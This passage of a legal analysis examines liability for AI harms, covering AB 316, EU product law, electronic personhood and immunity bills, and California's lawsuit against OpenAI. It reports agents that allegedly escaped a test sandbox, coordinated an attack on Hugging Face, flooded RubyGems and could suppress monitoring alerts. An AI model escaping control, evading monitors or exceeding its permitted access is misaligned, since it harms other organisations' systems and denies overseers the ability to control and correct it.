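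The two arguments still lead to different trials. If the autonomy defence were valid, the developer could win by proving that the model had acted independently. Under the foreseeability argument, that proof is not enough, and the court has to examine the developer's conduct. The supplier can ask which tests the company ran, what its earlier models did and how its framework covers agents that evade control. It can also point out that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had entered other organisations' systems by July 2026. The developer only had to foresee unauthorised access that damages somebody's systems, not the spoiled vaccines in particular, and after 2026 it is hard to deny that such access was foreseeable.

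If the model's behaviour was of a truly new kind, the developer might win, and the supplier would bear the loss. The model's unpredictability can therefore still excuse the developer, but only to the extent that a careful developer would also have been surprised.

The developer might also argue that the model's decision was a superseding cause, an independent event that breaks the connection between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. An unexpected crime by a stranger sometimes has this effect. AB 316 allows evidence about causation, so the developer could use the term, but the argument would still amount to the barred defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Accepting it would leave the ban with almost no effect, so there is good reason to expect courts to reject it. Evidence that the refrigeration had already failed an hour before the break-in would be different, because it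 would show that the agent did not cause the loss.

Finally, the developer could blame the supplier or the clinics. If the supplier had left a default password on its controls and the jury assigned it 20 per cent of the fault, the supplier would recover $2.4 million instead of $3 million. The developer could also argue that the clinics gave the agent too much access, but it could not ask the jury to assign a share of the fault to the model. Under Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, the supplier could get its case to the jury more easily, because it would be enough that the break-in would be a crime if a human did it.

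### Software and learning systems in European law

The EU has gone further than the United States in treating software as a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly counts software as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and its preamble treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must change their own laws to implement it, so victims will sue under national rules.

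A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning after its release affects this. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm this causes. This comes close to AB 316, but AB 316 only removes a defence, and the victim must still prove the claim. The directive can make the manufacturer pay without proof of carelessness.

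A court can also help victims prove their case by ordering the manufacturer to disclose relevant documents. If the manufacturer refuses, the court may presume that the product was defective. It can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the victim has shown that it is likely.

However, foreseeability can still matter, because a manufacturer can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough, while the product was under its control, for anyone to discover the defect. Member states can restrict this defence. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, so a developer's own ignorance is no excuse. A developer could still argue that no known method would have revealed a hidden tendency in its model. The preamble's sentence about unexpected behaviour weighs against accepting that argument,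 but the defence is part of the directive's binding text and the preamble is not.

The directive protects only natural persons. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property or data, but not property used exclusively for business. A patient injured by an AI-controlled device could claim under the directive, but the vaccine supplier would have to sue under national law and normally prove fault.

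In 2022, the Commission proposed a second directive for such cases, the AI Liability Directive. Once a victim had shown that a developer or user was at fault, courts could in some circumstances have presumed that this fault led to the AI's harmful output. They could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so. Businesses harmed by AI therefore still have to link a developer's carelessness to the model's action without the help of the proposed presumption.

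### Electronic persons

A model could only be liable itself if the law recognised it as a person. In February 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the Commission to consider, in the long run, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The idea had a precedent, since companies are also legal persons. If robots had compulsory insurance, victims could have claimed against the robot instead of working out which of several firms was at fault.

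The objection to making a robot liable is that somebody has to supply the money it would pay to victims. A manufacturer could give it very little, leaving victims to sue a defendant that could not pay them. In 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics signed an open letter that called the proposal inappropriate on legal and ethical grounds. The Commission did not take up the proposal, and in 2020 the Parliament itself stated that AI systems have no legal personality. California's Senate committee quoted a similar warning by the legal scholar Michael Duffy that companies which profit from AI should not be able to use such ideas to avoid liability for their creations.

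The US states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, animals and features of the natural environment. As introduced in 2025, Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare AI systems nonsentient, make owners and users responsible for harm from AI, and make developers liable for defects.

Laws that deny AI legal personhood, such as Idaho's, protect victims less than they seem to. They make it impossible to sue the model, but a defendant can still blame something that isn't a legal person. For example, a shipowner can sometimes avoid liability by proving that an extraordinary storm sank the cargo. A developer in Idaho could in principle make the same argument about its model's behaviour. To prevent that, a state needs a rule like AB 316, which limits what defendants may plead.

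### Immunity in exchange for safety reports

Some legislators have considered protecting developers instead. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) distinguishes two alternatives to ordinary liability: immunity for companies that accept measures such as audits and disclosure, and compensation funds that pay victims without a finding of fault.

Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have shielded a frontier developer from liability for critical harm unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report. The bill defined critical harm almost as New York's first RAISE bill did, including the $1 billion threshold and the coverage of crimes by unsupervised models. It would therefore have protected negligent developers from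 liability for the same kinds of harm that legislators elsewhere were writing frontier laws to address.

It would also have given developers more protection for larger disasters than for smaller ones. A negligent developer whose agent caused $900 million in damage would have been liable for all of it under ordinary law, but could have owed nothing if the damage had reached $1.1 billion.

OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that the approach reduced serious risks while still letting people and businesses have the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that the law usually disregards a defendant's state of mind when an activity is highly dangerous, and that intent involving AI would be very hard to prove. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called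 the exchange "pretty indefensible".

The best argument for such an exchange is Ramakrishnan's, that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for dangers. But SB 3444 required little beyond what California's SB 53 already requires of large developers, and SB 53 gives them no immunity. A developer could even have skipped the new documents for a model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks from one it had already evaluated.

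The bill never left committee. The Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May after it missed a series of deadlines, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). That month, the legislature instead passed SB 315, which requires yearly audits, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

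Other proposals offered narrower protection. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield developers that publish certain technical documents from some claims over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems. It would not excuse recklessness. California's SB 813, as it stood that month, would have given developers with certified models a presumption against liability that a victim could rebut with evidence of carelessness. Under SB 3444, the same evidence would have made no difference once the harm was large enough.

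## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Bonta sued on behalf of the people of California, and Hugging Face is not a party. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, along with up to 100 defendants whom the state has not yet identified. The state still has to prove the complaint's factual allegations.

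### What the state alleges about the tests

The state alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models could find new vulnerabilities and carry out cyberattacks on their own. It also alleges that OpenAI tested them in a "flawed and exploitable" environment, without proper oversight, after deliberately leaving out safeguards that it puts on its public products. OpenAI has acknowledged turning those safeguards off, so the dispute is mainly about whether the company was careless.

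The state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) describes two examples. In May and June, agents allegedly uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language, and made about 17,000 edits to a site called DseWiki. RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts from 12 to 16 May, and its administrators removed more than 500 packages. These incidents would have been useful warnings only if OpenAI knew at the time, or should have known, that its own agents were responsible.

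The California Attorney General's complaint and OpenAI's August report differ on how OpenAI learned that it had lost control. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned this only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to the report, an internal alert led OpenAI's investigators to the agents. Neither account reflects well on the company's monitoring, since Hugging Face had already found and stopped the intrusion.

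### The unfair competition claim

Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code prohibits "unfair competition", which covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, as well as misleading advertising. The state doesn't have to show that OpenAI harmed a competitor. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law, and fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company didn't mean to. Unfairness is vaguer, and California courts differ on how to test for it in consumer cases. Some weigh the harm against the company's reasons for the practice, while others ask whether the practice conflicts with a policy that legislators have adopted.

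The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's assurances about its tests were deceptive because the company promised robust monitoring and sandboxes strong enough to hold its models, but did not follow its own internal policies. OpenAI's admission that it had monitoring software and did not run it on these tests helps the state's case. The company could reply that its statements were too general to mislead anyone, or that people choosing a chatbot pay no attention to how its maker tests research models. The outcome will depend on the exact wording of OpenAI's statements.

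The Attorney General and certain other public lawyers can sue under section 17200 without showing that anyone lost money, but private plaintiffs must have lost money or property themselves. Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits brought their own case under the same section against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The nonprofits will have to show their own loss, which California's Supreme Court made easier in 2023 when it ruled that an organisation may qualify by diverting resources to counter a threat to its mission.

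California is seeking a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation of section 17200, EconoTimes reports. The total depends on how the court counts violations. OpenAI would owe $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control, or $44 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack. Counting misleading statements could produce a much larger figure. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

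The state also asks the court to make OpenAI return money to people who lost it or give up profits from the practices at issue. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI* that the state also seeks monetary damages. But the complaint's title mentions only penalties, court orders and equitable relief, and section 17200 does not provide for damages.

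### The public nuisance claim

California's Civil Code defines a nuisance broadly, to include anything that interferes with people's comfortable enjoyment of life or property by harming health or obstructing the free use of property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once, and courts also require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable. Examples include a blocked road and a factory whose smoke fills a neighbourhood. Under section 3494, authorised public officials may abate a public nuisance, which means having it stopped or removed. Private parties can sue only if the nuisance injures them in some special way.

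Courts disagree about how far this old doctrine reaches. In 2017, a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes even though they knew it was poisonous. Four years later, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because a manufacturer no longer controls a drug after selling it.

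OpenAI would find it harder to use that argument, because it was running the agents itself and the state's case is mainly about OpenAI's tests. That makes the lawsuit more like one over a factory that leaks fumes than one over paint or pills. The comparison holds even though OpenAI lost control of its agents, because a factory owner whose tank leaks also loses control of the contents.

The state may find it harder to show that OpenAI harmed the public at large. Hugging Face, RubyGems and several databases are specific victims, and most Californians noticed nothing. The California Attorney General therefore relies on the risk to everyone who uses a computer system or internet connection. According to Barmann, the complaint warns that agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals, emergency infrastructure and financial institutions. A court can act against a threatened nuisance, but it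 will normally want evidence that the harm is likely, not just possible.

The complaint also argues that governments, businesses and ordinary users should not have to pay to protect themselves from an AI company's "unsafe experiments". Courts have long applied similar reasoning in nuisance cases, making a factory pay for a filter instead of making its neighbours seal their windows. If the state wins, a judge will have to decide what precautions OpenAI must take. An order might require the company to monitor every test of a dangerous model and keep such tests off the internet, which would give one company duties similar to those in SB 1047.

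### "Rogue" agents as a foreseeable danger

The complaint criticizes news reports and OpenAI's "self-serving statements" for evoking "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok", and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Barmann reports that at a press conference Bonta compared AI models to cars and toys, whose makers must also have proper safeguards when they build or test something that can hurt people. News coverage of the lawsuit still used the word "rogue". The Straits Times wrote in *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) that the company's agents "went rogue", and Lecher (2026) put the word in quotation marks in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*.

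Higgins had objected to the same word because AI cannot, in his view, take independent action. California Attorney General Bonta, by contrast, calls the agents autonomous throughout the complaint and describes them escaping, coordinating and attacking. But the complaint also refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", treating the agents' actions as the company's own conduct. The state can therefore accept nearly everything AI researchers mean by misalignment and still reject misalignment as an excuse.

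The complaint even uses misalignment as evidence, arguing that OpenAI was "well aware" that its models do not behave predictably and may take destructive or deceptive actions to finish a task. A company that knows this, and also knows that the model can hack, has reason to expect trouble if it removes the safeguards and leaves a gap in the test environment. Similarly, under the traditional rule on dog bites, an owner who knew the dog was dangerous is liable even though the dog chose to bite.

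The complaint calls the models unpredictable and the attack predictable, as OpenAI's lawyers may point out, but the two claims are compatible. A company can foresee that an unpredictable hacking system may attack somebody if it gets out, even if nobody could have known that the agents would look for test answers at Hugging Face. The state still has to prove that OpenAI knew enough before July. As evidence, it cites nearly a decade of the company's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks.

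Some of the state's other evidence is too recent to show what OpenAI knew in July. Boone reports that the complaint mentions OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The complaint also cites a research report, published by OpenAI a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both documents are better evidence of a continuing danger, which the state must show if it wants a court to control future tests.

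This use of OpenAI's research somewhat supports Ramakrishnan's worry that liability may discourage developers from studying dangers. However, the complaint also accuses OpenAI of hiding incidents, so silence would also be legally risky.

### More than 80 losses of control

California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number changes the case considerably, because a single escape would be easier to present as a freak accident. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) describes all these incidents as undisclosed, but that can't be quite right, since Bonta counts the Hugging Face attack among them and OpenAI had announced that attack in July.

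The complaint's introduction also doesn't define a loss of control or sort the 80 incidents by severity. The count might include both an agent that opened a forbidden web page for a few seconds and one that stole a company's data. If most of the incidents were minor and OpenAI's staff stopped them quickly, the company could present them as proof that its monitoring usually worked, but it would need to release the details to make that argument convincing.

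The dispute over the state's investigation centres on those details. Bonta opened the investigation by early September and said that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). On 1 October, he announced that his office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, as Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reported that day.

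The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also accuses the company of withholding details of "the full universe of incidents" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to.

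California and OpenAI have not made their discussions about the subpoena public. Companies often negotiate for weeks over the scope of a subpoena, and the state sued less than seven weeks after announcing this one. The state could have asked a court to enforce the subpoena instead, but the lawsuit gives it stronger tools, including the power to question OpenAI's employees under oath. A judge can now decide which records the company must hand over.

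### OpenAI's response and its likely defences

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. Pusateri also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

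There is some support for that objection. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits allege incidents at several companies, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. Their complaint cites a news story that attributes the report to an Anthropic model. But the objection is a weak legal defence, because prosecutors don't have to sue every offender at once, and a practice can be careless even if a whole industry follows it. The statement may also make it harder for OpenAI to argue that the problem was unforeseeable, since in it the company points out that all its competitors have noticed the problem.

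A better argument is that the attack was new. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", and it was certainly new for hundreds of agents to coordinate an attack through their own message board. Careful engineers might have expected one agent to escape without expecting this coordination. The argument is less persuasive for the failure that made the attack possible, since developers build sandboxes in case a model tries to get out.

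The company can also rely on its voluntary disclosures. Much of what the public knows about the attack comes from its August report and from the outside researchers it invited in. When setting penalties under section 17200, the court must consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was and whether it was wilful, so cooperation could lower the penalties. OpenAI might add that it has already fixed the problem and needs no court order. According to Mills, the company announced on the day of the lawsuit that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing. A court may still want a binding order, because a company can abandon a voluntary measure at any time.

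The limited damage from the attack would matter most to the nuisance claim, which requires a substantial interference with the public. It would matter less to the unfair competition claim, because the state can win penalties under that law even if nobody lost anything.

OpenAI's best chance of an early victory is probably to ask the judge to dismiss the nuisance claim before trial, on the ground that nuisance law does not cover the alleged conduct even if every allegation is true. It could argue that legislators should write the rules for AI tests because they can hold hearings and set technical standards, and that developers can learn little about what they must do from a doctrine developed for smoke and blocked roads. This is a serious objection to vague court orders, but it would not defeat the deception claim, because companies have long known that they must not mislead their customers.

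OpenAI did not raise the autonomy defence in its public response, although AB 316 might not bar it in a suit by the state. Pusateri did use the word "misalignment", but to describe something the company is working on.

### Why the state relied on older law

The complaint's caption cites only the unfair competition and nuisance statutes, and its introduction does not mention SB 53. Boone, Johnson and EconoTimes do not mention an SB 53 claim either. SB 53 could still be part of the case, because the state can use a breach of almost any other law to show an "unlawful" practice under section 17200. A breach of SB 53 could therefore support the unfair competition claim without the statute appearing in the caption.

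The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and disregarding its own policies, and these allegations resemble violations of SB 53. But to sue under that law, the state would have had to connect OpenAI's statements to the law's narrow definition of catastrophic risk and show that the policies were part of OpenAI's framework. It would also have been hard to base a suit on the duty to report incidents, since a state official had testified in August that the breach did not meet the reporting threshold.

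The remedies also favor the older laws. SB 53 allows a much larger penalty for each violation, but it gives no power to order a company to change its tests. Under the older laws, a judge can order the company to stop. An order is more useful to the state than a fine because the state's main concern is what OpenAI's next models might do.

OpenAI might argue that the legislature considered frontier AI, chose a light set of duties, and did not want courts to add heavier ones. That argument should fail. In a 1999 case that raised a similar problem, California's Supreme Court held that plaintiffs cannot use section 17200 against conduct that the legislature has specifically permitted, but that failing to prohibit something is different from permitting it. Nothing in SB 53 permits a developer to test hacking agents in an insecure sandbox, and the law leaves other legal duties in place.

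Bonta also had a third possible basis for the suit. In 2025, he cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in return for a binding agreement that included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks. The caption does not mention a breach of that agreement. Although California had a new AI statute and a contract with the company, its lawyers relied on laws that would apply equally to companies outside AI, such as a paint manufacturer. This choice suggests that a developer's responsibility for a misaligned model does not depend on frontier legislation. It also leaves one judge to decide, long after the event, how a developer should have tested its model.

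### Other official inquiries and the state of the case

Other authorities are pursuing OpenAI, mostly over ChatGPT. Florida sued on 1 June 2026 on ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General wants to hold Altman personally liable, while California's complaint does not name him. A Florida ruling on nuisance would not bind a California judge, but lawyers on both sides would cite it.

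On 14 October, eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the suits share large identical passages and make many claims that resemble earlier ones against Meta. These cases concern children's safety and dangerous advice from the chatbot, so they raise different questions from those raised by an attack during testing.

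The Hugging Face attack had already led to a private suit in September. A public interest law nonprofit accused OpenAI of failing to rein in agents it knew were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports from 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers. An industry-wide inquiry would at least address OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out.

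Bonta's case has barely begun. On 22 November, he repeated in a newsletter that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court had ruled on the allegations by then. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint, so OpenAI may not formally answer before mid-December.
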